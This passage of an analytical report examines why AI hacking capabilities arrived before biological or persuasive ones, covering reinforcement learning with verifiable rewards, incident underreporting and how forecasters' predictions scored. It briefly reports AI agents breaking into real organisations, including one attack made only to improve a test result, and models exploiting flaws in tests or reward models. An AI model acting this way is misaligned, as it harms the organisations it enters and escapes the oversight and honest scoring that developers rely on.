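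### How much harm the incidents did

In 2023, OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people. None of these incidents is reported to have done damage on that scale.

Most of the first serious AI incidents did less damage than ordinary data breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several such breaches in Australia. Breaches at the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, each affected more than nine million people. A 2024 attack on MediSecure, which handled electronic prescriptions, exposed the information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration. Operation Snowball is the only AI case that may have exposed personal data on a similar scale.

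Even many breaches of that size would fall short of OpenAI's definition. If, for illustration, each person affected by the MediSecure breach suffered $100 of damage, the total would be about $1.3 billion, and it would take about 155 such breaches to reach $200 billion. The number of stolen records is also a poor guide to deaths, which would be more likely if an attacker shut down hospitals or power supplies.

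The definition, however, covers what could happen, so an incident can reveal a catastrophic risk without causing a catastrophe. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for this reason. The agents found previously unknown flaws and used them against a real company only to get a better test result. Someone who wanted to cause damage could give similar agents a harmful goal. The attack is therefore strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but it doesn't show how much damage such agents could do to a hospital network or a power grid.

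### Incidents that nobody reports

Much of this evidence comes from the companies whose models were involved, which have the best records but also choose what to publish. In Anthropic's account of its tests, its newest model looked better than its older ones, though the company cautioned that three incidents were too few to establish a trend.

The Hugging Face incident is the best documented because the company published an account and outsiders examined the agents' records. But OpenAI set the dates that METR and its partner Redwood Research could investigate, and those dates excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and described those agents as often unreliable. They took no payment,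 but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Victims can't be relied on to report incidents, because they may not notice them. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's agents entered had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account. Australia's government didn't notice the Medicare breach until OpenAI wrote to it. Pham found Operation Snowball during a routine check of a public database of online threats. The true number of incidents is therefore probably higher than the number publicly known.

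The gap between attempted misuse and publicly reported misuse is likely to be larger for persuasion and biology than for hacking. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's machines that an investigator can find months later. Someone who changes their mind after talking to a covert chatbot may never learn there was anything to report. A would-be attacker who asks a model for help with a biological weapon, fails in the laboratory and gives up may leave no victim. Hacking came first among the serious incidents that people detected and made public, but that is weaker evidence that it came first among all attempts at misuse.

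## Why hacking and agents moved ahead

The leading explanation is a training method that works best when a computer can check the result. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program scores the attempts by checking the answers, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) dated its rise to OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024.

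### Learning from tests

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a weather program needs a new function that finds the median of a list of temperatures. The developer writes four tests, which cover an odd number of readings, an even number, a single reading and an empty list. An older test confirms that the program's chart still shows the readings in the order in which they arrived. The model makes four attempts:

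| Attempt | What the code does | New tests passed | Older test | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Returns the middle item without sorting the list | 1 of 4 | Passes | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| B | Sorts correctly but crashes on an empty list | 3 of 4 | Passes | 0.75 | +0.63 |
| C | Handles every case but reorders the original list, which scrambles the chart | 4 of 4 | Fails | 0 | −1.26 |
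| D | Sorts a copy and handles every case | 4 of 4 | Passes | 1 | +1.26 |

The scoring rule comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. The reward is the share of requested checks that the code passes, and it falls to zero if the code breaks anything that used to work. The last column compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

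Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it is more likely to write code like B and D and less likely to write code like A and C. Nobody has to explain what was wrong with A, or even read it. The cycle then repeats with another task.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described this cycle at scale. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. A program compared maths answers with the correct ones and ran code against prepared tests. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

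The method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail about 66% of the time, and with pass-or-fail scoring the training then has nothing to reinforce. Partial credit helps, and so does earlier training on relevant material. Guo and colleagues noted that their model had already been trained on a substantial amount of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for the training to select from.

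Hacking suits this method because it is easy to check whether a model has retrieved the hidden string from a practice machine. Hacking skills may also improve without specific training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This is plausible, since finding a flaw requires understanding code and exploiting it usually requires writing some. But outsiders can't inspect the training data to check how much security work the coding tasks contained.

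Mehta and colleagues found that agents can learn a lot from a small number of good tasks. They trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks, and its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On one, where the model must build complete systems that take hours, its successes rose from one in 20 to five in 20, although it had never trained on anything that long. That is a small sample, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the tasks and sells training data.

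Their analysis of the failures is more informative than the scores. On one benchmark, the untrained model's typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the required tests, but the model often forgot a requirement or broke something that had worked before. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved, and training shortened the median attempt from 150 steps to 98. The same group had earlier trained a model on office work that included no software engineering, and that model's score on a coding benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. If training teaches a model to finish the tasks it starts, coding, hacking and other long computer tasks could improve together.

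### Slower feedback for persuasion and laboratory work

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that a task is easier to train for when people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. He called this "verifier's law", but it is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured whether ease of training is proportional to verifiability, as he claimed.

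| Skill | How a developer can score an attempt | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and hacking | Run tests, or see whether the model got into a practice machine | Seconds to hours | The model may exploit a gap in the tests |
| Biology questions | Compare the answer with a key | Seconds | A correct answer may not help anyone in a laboratory |
| Persuasion | Survey a person before and after a conversation | Minutes, or months for a lasting effect | People's answers also change for other reasons |
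| Laboratory work | Have someone follow the advice and inspect the result | Days to weeks | Good advice can fail in clumsy hands |

Persuasion is noisy as well as slow. Suppose people's ratings vary by about 20 points for reasons unrelated to the conversation, and a developer wants to know which of two styles of argument is better when the true difference is two points. A common rule of thumb gives

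people needed for each style ≈ 16 × (20 ÷ 2)² = 1,600

The 3,200 conversations needed to settle one comparison would take 480 hours of people's time, at nine minutes each. Reinforcement learning can use noisier scores than this because errors average out over many attempts, but noisier scores require more attempts.

In his interview with Asterisk, Kokotajlo said that turning changes in users' opinions into a reward was a substantial technical problem. His interviewer, Clara Collier, added that this was very hard on the timescales that reinforcement learning needs. Kokotajlo had also heard from someone at OpenAI that product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell subscriptions. A company can record a subscription renewal far more easily than a change in opinion, though the two aren't the same.

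Developers can avoid some of the delay by collecting human ratings once and training a second model to predict them. Hackenburg and colleagues used such a model to make a small chatbot more persuasive, so progress was possible despite slow feedback. But the chatbot may learn to raise its predicted ratings and stop improving with people. Guo and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained DeepSeek's model to give generally helpful answers. They used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps of one training stage, because longer use could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

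Training models directly for laboratory work is even harder. Mehta and colleagues' training run used about 13,800 attempts. If each attempt were a two-week experiment and a laboratory could run 50 at a time, they would take more than ten years. Robots could shorten that time, and Guo and colleagues suggested that future models might use biological or chemical reagents to test their answers in the real world.

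The speed of feedback seems to matter within software too. Guo and colleagues reported that their model improved greatly at programming contests but not much at software engineering. They attributed the smaller gain to how long each engineering task took to evaluate. This is useful evidence for the feedback account because the developer and the model were the same in both cases, but it comes from only one model, and engineering tasks also differ from contest problems in other ways.

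The rapid rise in biology scores is consistent with the feedback account, because most of those scores come from questions with known answers. DeepSeek's model did well on graduate-level biology questions after training on mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. If feedback drives progress, models should improve quickly at biology questions and more slowly at hands-on help, which broadly matches the record. It is less clear how quickly they should improve at written protocols and experimental plans, which experts can mark but a computer often can't.

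### How far the training carries over

Practice on checkable tasks can explain why hacking moved ahead only if it improves some skills more than others. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of a small model on different prompts and rewards. Training on maths problems with an automatic check raised one coding score from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems contained almost no programming. It also raised the model's win rate on a test of open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. But a copy trained on ordinary chat and rewarded by a learned model of human preferences reached 61.2% on the same test.

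That supports the idea that checkable training helps some skills much more than others. Another result from the same work fits the leading account less well. The copy trained on chat scored 79.2% on a standard maths test, almost the same as the 79.8% scored by the copy trained on maths. Much of the gain in reasoning may therefore not require an automatic check, perhaps because a good preference model has already learned to recognise sound answers. The check still helped somewhat on the hardest competition problems. The training runs were also short, and models exploiting a learned judge may become a bigger problem in longer ones.

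In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found less consistent transfer. They trained two models from different families on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tasks outside maths and coding one got better while the other got worse. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found limited gains outside maths, although reinforcement learning preserved other skills better than training a model to imitate examples did.

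Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the training creates abilities or makes a model use existing ones more often. In maths especially, it tended to raise success on the first attempt but lower the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the same pattern holds for hacking, first-attempt scores would exaggerate how much the training helps an attacker who can try many times. But on one reasoning task where the original model rarely succeeded, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues did not test hacking, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones.

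The line between checkable and uncheckable skills may also move. *RLPR* (2025) proposes a method for general subjects that rewards a model based on the probability it assigns to a known good answer, with no separate checking program. The method still needs a known answer, so it would help more with textbook biology than with persuading a stranger.

### Other explanations for the order

Training with checkable rewards can't explain all of this progress, because METR's time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, years before o1. This training may explain why growth sped up after 2024. Larger models and the huge supply of public code presumably drove much of the earlier growth.

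Commercial demand clearly influenced what developers trained for. Kokotajlo had expected companies to turn language models into agents by training them on games, but they built practice environments for maths, coding and web research instead. He later realised that processing a game's images was very expensive and that a chatbot able to play Minecraft would bring in little extra money. Games keep score automatically, so an easily checked task evidently isn't enough to make developers train for it if nobody wants to pay for the skill.

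Demand isn't enough on its own either. Companies would pay for good judgement, but in METR's November 2026 tests, models were weaker on tasks that depended on it. Customers wanted coding, and computers could also check the results. Persuasion is harder to classify, because advertisers and campaigns would pay for it, but an AI company has obvious reasons not to advertise a chatbot that changes its users' political views.

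Hacking needs no physical supply chain, which helps explain why it caused incidents before biology did. This doesn't explain why hacking scores grew quickly in tests, since answering the biology questions required no materials either. It also doesn't explain why hacking moved ahead of persuasion, which doesn't need a laboratory either.

Quick rewards for attackers also explain only part of hacking's lead. A break-in can yield money or secret files within hours, so criminals and spies have good reason to try new tools. But online fraud, which depends on persuasion, also pays quickly, so the same incentive should have favoured persuasion too. The developers' agents that broke into real organisations had no use for money, and test scores rose on practice networks with nothing worth stealing. If incentives were the main cause, criminals who had learned to use older models should have done about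 as well with them as with newer ones. More ambitious attacks after the release of stronger models would suggest that capability mattered more.

Measurement could also have made hacking's lead look larger than it was. Wei observed that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify, because other kinds struggled to become popular. Developers can use an automatically checked test for both evaluation and training, so the skills that are easiest to train are also the ones whose progress is easiest to measure. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute has tracked hacking since 2023 and built harder tests as models improved. No comparable series exists for persuasion or laboratory skill.

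METR's comparisons across domains only partly fill this gap, because comparisons built from existing benchmarks tend to leave out skills that are hard to score.

Some sceptics think the hacking results were exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts of damage, but it is weaker evidence that the models lacked the skill, because safeguards or software fixes might have prevented attacks. The break-ins of 2025 and 2026 also make it hard to attribute the growth in hacking ability to better tests alone.

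A developer could separate some of these explanations by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation and leaving checkable coding tasks out of one. Both would face the same market and take the same tests, so a large gap in hacking skill would point to the training. Researchers could examine the measurement explanation by repeating the laboratory trial and the persuasion experiments every year with the same tasks and comparison groups. If those skills grew as fast as hacking, much of hacking's apparent lead would be due to the tests available. Until someone runs these studies, the best-supported explanation is checkable training combined with demand for coding. Supply chains and quick rewards mainly help explain which skills people then misused.

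### Forecasts made when models only talked

In July 2023, while describing the dangers of more autonomous systems, Amodei told senators that most AI systems were "passive and merely converse with users". He expected those dangers to arrive only after large-scale misuse of biology.

A system that can only talk can do harm by giving people dangerous information, which naturally raises worries about biological weapons, or by persuading them, which raises worries about propaganda. Advice to hackers looked less valuable because they would still have to do the hacking themselves.

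The economics blogger Noah Smith stated this reasoning in early 2023 and later explained where it had failed. He argued that language models could destroy humanity only by convincing people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or by teaching them how, for example by educating bioterrorists. In 2026, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that this would still have been right if he had said "chatbots" instead of "language models". A chatbot is one use of a language model, and the same model can write code and run it as an agent. Smith had missed that code "is just a language", and one that is easier to learn because a computer can check whether it works.

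Smith thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, shared his view. He quoted a 2022 scenario in which Yudkowsky imagined a hostile AI emailing DNA sequences to a supplier and persuading or bribing someone to mix the resulting proteins. Even this far more capable system acts on the world through messages and a human helper. But Yudkowsky was describing how an AI could kill everyone, not forecasting which hazard would come first.

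After his correction, Smith still feared AI bioterrorism most, but he now imagined a terrorist whose AI could write software and break into automated virology laboratories. He also cited o3's strong results on a virology test. In his scenario, hacking replaces some of the laboratory skill that a novice lacks. The attack depends on laboratories becoming far more automated. Smith said he was not a biology expert and did not know whether it was possible.

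Basing a near-term forecast on chatbots was reasonable in 2023, because the advance Smith considers most important, training with automatic checks, came later. But some clues were already public. Models could write code, and Mehta and colleagues cite work from that year in which researchers rewarded a model for the share of software tests it passed. Steinhardt had based his hacking forecast partly on automatic checking, by considering which skills a model could practise and check. The text-only view was based on what a chatbot could say to a person.

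## How the predictions scored, and how to forecast an order of arrival

Smith could find his mistake because he had stated the assumption behind his forecast. The better-known predictions are harder to score, because they rarely ranked all the hazards and each forecaster had a different kind of arrival in mind. The table scores four of them in each of the five senses of arrival. "Not predicted" means that the forecaster made no claim that can be checked against that kind of evidence.

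| Sense of arrival | Amodei, July 2023: help with biological weapons in two to three years | Altman, October 2023: superhuman persuasion well before general intelligence | Kokotajlo, August 2021: propaganda first, useful agents by 2026 | UK government, October 2023: digital risks lead to 2025, political risks catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Right: a model matched the top virology team by April 2025 | Right so far: a model beat champion debaters in text chats | Partly right: chatbots persuade, but most of the effect fades | Not predicted |
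| Company threshold | Right, but only through precautionary designations | Untestable: OpenAI stopped rating persuasion | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Measured uplift | Open: large at a computer, not shown in a laboratory | Not predicted | Untested | Not predicted |
| Real misuse or incident | No known attack, but the forecast was conditional | Too vague: "very strange outcomes" | Partly right: covert campaigns use chatbots, with unknown effect | Right order, but the main incidents came late |
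| Serious harm | None, but the forecast was conditional | Not predicted | Wrong about the divided internet, which is outside OpenAI's definition anyway | No severe harm yet, so the ranking by impact is untested |
| Main flaw as a forecast | Depends on missing guardrails | No date or definition | A story without probabilities | Very broad categories |

Amodei's good score on thresholds depends partly on his own company's judgement, since Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4 under a rule it wrote itself. But other developers made similar judgements. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which added safeguards to its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model.

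Measured uplift is closest to what Amodei described, and the result is still open. The laboratory trial near Boston ended in August 2025, four weeks into his window, so it did not test models released in the remaining eleven months. His predicted order fared worse than his dates. He expected large-scale biological misuse to come before trouble from autonomous systems, but developers' agents broke into real organisations in spring and summer 2026, when no such misuse had come to light.

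We can't fully score Altman's prediction that persuasion would come "well before" general intelligence until general intelligence arrives. Persuasion is ahead for now, because in November 2026 METR still found models weak at tasks requiring judgement. But if AI surpasses people at everything in 2027, the gap will be only about a year, and Altman never said how long he meant by "well before".

Kokotajlo has said that his prediction about propaganda was wrong. He was closer on agents, the other half of his predicted order. He expected useful agents in 2026, and the espionage campaign of September 2025 suggests that this date was, if anything, slightly late.

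The British ranking fits the known incidents best, but most of the incidents that match it came after its deadline of about April 2025. Anthropic identified the first closely documented intruder using Claude in June 2025. The UK government also expected generative AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones. That describes the espionage campaign well, since the hackers mostly used standard tools. It doesn't fit agents that attack a company to improve their test scores, but those attacks came a year after the deadline.

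### OpenAI's three firsts

Which capability came first in OpenAI's ratings depends on which level counts as arrival. Persuasion was the first category above Low, in August 2024. Biology was the first that OpenAI treated as High, in July 2025, and cybersecurity was the first to reach Critical, in September 2026.

Persuasion led only briefly. About a month after publishing GPT-4o's ratings, OpenAI rated its o1-preview model Medium for weapons as well. According to Epoch AI, persuasion and weapons were both at Medium when a forecasting survey opened at the end of 2024, while hacking and autonomy were still at Low. Hacking became the first category to reach Critical less than two years later, but a forecaster who extended the December 2024 rankings would have put it near the end.

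OpenAI also changed the categories midway, in its April 2025 revision, removing persuasion and replacing the old weapons category with one for biology and chemistry. Persuasion was therefore not eligible for the second or third of these firsts.

The biology rating was a precaution, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the Critical rating in cybersecurity. Under the revised framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan a release. A developer might reasonably want firmer evidence before accepting this extra requirement.

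These firsts are useful to different people. July 2025 was the important date for a biosecurity official who wanted to know when a developer would first restrict a model. That date would have been of little use to a hospital's network administrator, who needed to know when a model could attack well-defended systems without help.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Amodei warned about a world without appropriate guardrails, and developers then built some. Scoring the absence of an attack as simply a wrong prediction would treat a false alarm the same as a successful precaution, and would penalise forecasters whose warnings persuaded people to act.

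A year without an attack can be weak evidence against a forecaster who warned of one. Suppose the forecaster puts the yearly chance of an attack at 10% without safeguards and 1% with them, while a sceptic puts it at 0.5% either way. If developers adopt the safeguards and no attack occurs that year, the forecaster had given that outcome a 99% chance and the sceptic 99.5%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by only 1.005 to 1. After ten such years the ratio is still about 1.05 to 1. Without safeguards, ten years with no attack would favour the sceptic by about 2.7 to 1.

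OpenAI's warning about biology in June 2025 followed this pattern. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach High, and the company increased its safety testing (Fortune, 2025). A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards. It gave a similar warning about hacking on December 10, which Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). About two months later, OpenAI treated a model as High in that category.

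Both warnings correctly predicted the ratings, regardless of what attackers later did. They were also easy to get right, because OpenAI decides its own ratings and can test a model before anyone outside sees it. By December, it had already seen its models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles rise from 27% in August to 76% in November.

A low forecast can depend on the same kind of unstated condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some participants doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier, smaller events to trigger protective rules. Such a person may think AI is very dangerous and still give the same low number as someone who thinks it is harmless.

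Forecasters should still be scored, since a warning that no result could contradict would be useless. Researchers can test Amodei's claim without waiting for an attack by repeating the laboratory trial with newer models and the safeguards switched off. A clear failure to help novices would count against him. Models that anyone can download offer a second test, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the models. If those models become as capable as the ones that worried Anthropic in 2025, the guardrails in his condition will be missing, at least on the developers' side, and each year without an attack will be stronger evidence against his claim.

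Forecasters can also write the condition into the question. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions for simplified networks, in which the answer to one question changes the probabilities of later ones. A forecaster could build a tree for Amodei's warning by first asking whether the leading developers would adopt strong safeguards by July 2025, then estimating the chance of measured uplift and the chance of an attack in each case. Scorers could mark only the estimates for the case that occurred, since nobody would observe the other, but the forecaster couldn't decide afterwards how much the safeguards mattered.

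### How little one correct order proves

Three hazards can arrive in six orders, so someone who ranks biology, persuasion and hacking at random has a one in six chance of being right. If a dozen people guess, about two can be expected to get the order right by luck.

Getting the order right is therefore only modest evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled forecaster gets the order right half the time, three times as often as a guesser. Someone who initially gave a forecaster a 20% chance of being skilled should raise that to about 43% after one correct order, and to roughly 69% after a second correct order about other hazards.

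The odds get much worse for the scorer if the forecaster can choose the sense of arrival afterwards. If the orders in the five senses were independent, a random guess would match at least one of them with probability

1 − (5 ÷ 6)⁵ ≈ 60%

A model that does well on tests is more likely to cross a threshold, so the real orders aren't independent. The true figure is therefore lower, but still well above one in six. A wrong order deserves the same caution, because even a forecaster who is right half the time will often be wrong.

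### Forecasts with numbers

In 2023, nobody seems to have published probabilities for the whole order of arrival. *2023 in AI predictions*, a compilation of dated forecasts, mostly covers when AI will match or surpass people in general. In one entry, Jai Bhavnani expected attackers to use flaws found by AI to exploit more than 90% of smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) within three years. That forecast doesn't compare hacking with anything else.

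The closest thing to a forecast of the order of arrival is a play-money market, Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, which uses OpenAI's December 2023 definitions. In April 2026 the odds were 24% for weapons, 23% for AI self-improvement, 19% each for hacking and persuasion, and 15% for none by 2030. The weapons and hacking figures each combine two options. OpenAI had by then treated models as High in biology and hacking, so the nearly even odds look strange.

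The market's rules probably explain part of this. Its author will choose a winner only when at least 90% confident that a model has met one of the definitions first, and "we cannot rule it out" falls short of that. Traders also disagreed about the definitions. One was tempted to argue that AI had already met the persuasion standard, because human propaganda had never swayed an election by persuading people. Others asked whether a list of steps counted as help with a weapon. Few people traded, so the odds are weak evidence of what forecasters generally believed.

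AI Digest, which publishes explainers and forecasts about AI, ran a much larger exercise, a survey of 421 people that was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later published the results.

| Category | Change in question | Median forecast | Result |
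|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Void, because OpenAI removed the category |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the result, where 0 is perfect and an answer of 50% always earns 0.25. The three resolved questions average

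(0.35² + 0.40² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the damage comes from biology. Without that question, the average would be a respectable 0.14.

It was unclear whether the biology question should count. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI now tracked the category differently. Epoch AI counted it as a yes and concluded that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for OpenAI's High rating. OpenAI had called its biology designations of that summer precautionary, and the laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. Forecasters certainly underestimated OpenAI's willingness to declare High, but they may have been more accurate about how much the models would help non-experts.

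Complacency is an unlikely explanation for the error, because the respondents were unusually worried about AI. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. They still thought a High rating for weapons was less likely than one for persuasion.

The survey doesn't show which order respondents expected, because the chance of each event by a deadline doesn't determine which comes first. For example, someone who agreed with the 40% for persuasion and the 30% for weapons might think that persuasion would reach High in every future where weapons did, but later. Weapons would then come first in 30% of futures and persuasion in only 10%, although persuasion was more likely overall. The survey also had no question about a High rating for hacking, presumably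 because hacking was then two levels below it.

Some evidence of an expected order comes from the forecasting site Metaculus. *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) asked when hacking would reach the High and Critical levels. It opened on July 1, 2025, along with matching questions on biology and self-improvement.

| Level | Forecast date | When OpenAI's models reached it |
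|---|---|---|
| High in biology | April 14, 2026 | July 2025, as a precaution |
| High in hacking | April 20, 2026 | February 2026, as a precaution |
| Critical in hacking | April 23, 2027 | September 2026 |
| Critical in biology | August 16, 2027 | Not by November 2026 |
| High in self-improvement | December 16, 2028 | November 2026, among released models |

If the precautionary designations count, the first three events came in the forecast order, and all of them came early. Self-improvement came next, about two years sooner than expected and ahead of Critical biology, which was forecast to precede it. But a single person supplied the dates for hacking and biology and put the two High ratings only six days apart, so getting the order right is weak evidence that anyone could foresee it. The self-improvement forecast had 45 contributors and was the least accurate of those that have come true.

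### The arrival formula and a worked case

Forecasters could at least make their reasoning about order explicit by applying the formula for steady growth to each hazard:

time to arrival = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

Two hypothetical hazards must grow by different amounts before they matter. Hazard A must become 64 times greater, which takes six doublings, and Hazard B must become eight times greater, which takes three. If B doubles every 12 months, it arrives after 36 months.

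If A doubles every eight months, it arrives after 48 months and comes second, but if it doubles every 4.7 months, it arrives after about 28 and comes first. The hazards and their thresholds are invented, but the two doubling times are AISI's successive estimates for hacking, made three months apart. An ordinary revision of one number can therefore reverse the order. A and B arrive together if A doubles every six months, because its six doublings then take 36 months, the same as B.

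Small changes in the other assumptions can reverse it again:

| Assumptions about hazard A | Months until A arrives | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 8 months | 48 | B |
| Doubles every 4.7 months | 28 | A |
| Doubles every 8 months for a year, then every 4.7 | 33 | A |
| Doubles every 4.7 months, but the threshold is four times higher | 38 | B |
| Doubles every 4.7 months, plus a year of work that AI can't speed up | 40 | B |

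The threshold is usually the least reliable of these numbers, because developers describe it in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company whose hacking threshold is "material uplift" that would let a "moderately skilled actor" find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Two reasonable people could turn that description into numbers that differ by a factor of four, enough to change the order in the example.

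Even the figure for current performance can be wrong. AI Digest told its respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 professional hacking puzzles, was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents forecast 62% for the end of 2025, and the result was 82%. The outdated starting point may explain some of the error. Based on respondents' comments, Epoch AI suggests that the forecasts were also low because some respondents had not extrapolated existing trends and many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

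Even good forecasters misjudge how the rate of progress will change. Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress in 2025 on nearly every benchmark the survey covered. Within two months of publishing her forecasts for 2026, she thought the ones about software were much too low.

The extra year in the last row of the table covers steps such as obtaining equipment or growing cells. A forecaster has to add it separately because better models don't shorten those steps. If an attacker can do this work while waiting for a better model, only the longer of the two delays matters. The formula also fails for skills whose scores can't keep doubling, such as persuasion measured by opinion change on a 100-point scale.

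The forecast should therefore be a probability. Suppose A's doubling time is equally likely to be 4.7 or eight months, and its threshold is equally likely to be the original one or four times higher. A then arrives after 28, 38, 48 or 64 months, each with a 25% chance, and only the 28-month arrival is earlier than B's. On these assumptions A has a 25% chance of arriving first, but a forecaster who used only the newest rate would predict that it will.

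### Lessons from the errors

Altman's prediction of "superhuman persuasion" shows why a forecast should specify whether it means an ability or its effects. A model has beaten champion debaters in chats, yet in June 2026 AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* still listed superhuman persuasion as a future event. It also gave a 79% chance that AI propaganda would significantly influence the 2028 US presidential election. Someone could consistently believe that the ability has arrived but the influence hasn't. Organisations that record incidents already make a similar distinction. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classes OpenAI's December warning as a hazard rather than an incident, because nobody had reported any harm.

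Test results and real uplift need separate forecasts, because forecasters underestimated how models would do on the virology test and overestimated the uplift in the laboratory trial. A single forecast of "biological capability" would have made these two errors hard to tell apart. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, so test results will usually come before evidence of real uplift. A forecaster who has predicted only the test result may treat it as settling the question of uplift too.

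Kokotajlo expected companies to train agents on games, which suggests that it is also useful to ask what feedback a developer could train on and whether anyone would pay for the skill. In 2023, the answers would have favoured coding and hacking over laboratory work. Feedback can suggest which skills will grow quickly, but it is a poor guide to the score on a particular test by a particular date. Some of AI Digest's respondents argued that software tasks especially suited the new training methods, but the median forecast for one coding benchmark was 88% and the actual score was 81%. On the hacking benchmark, respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low.

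Amodei's description of systems that "merely converse" was accurate in July 2023 but a poor basis for predicting 2025 and 2026. Forecasters should ask what the same model could do with new tools, such as a terminal or a laboratory robot, because these could change the order in which dangerous capabilities arrive even if the model itself doesn't improve.

Forecasters will rarely be certain of one order, and a plain ranking doesn't show how uncertain they are. The British officials gave probability ranges for some individual claims but none for their ranking of digital, political and physical risks. They could have divided 100% among the six possible orders. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to a favourite order and 10% to each of the others, while another gives every order an equal chance. One version of the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all six orders,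 and lower is better. The equal spread always scores 0.83, while the bolder forecast scores 0.30 if the favourite is right and 1.10 if it isn't. In practice the list of outcomes also needs to include ties and hazards that never arrive. The Manifold market, for example, had an option for none by 2030.

Finally, an estimate of timing should leave out severity. Amodei told the senators that the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). That combination is a sensible basis for deciding what to worry about, but a listener can't tell from it how soon he expected dangerous capabilities in biology compared with hacking.

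### Whether the order should matter for preparation

One objection to forecasting the order of arrival is that it addresses the wrong question. People insure a house against fire even though a burst pipe will probably come first. Likewise, governments should prepare for the worst hazard whatever the order, and even a correct prediction that hacking comes before biology would encourage dangerous complacency about biology.

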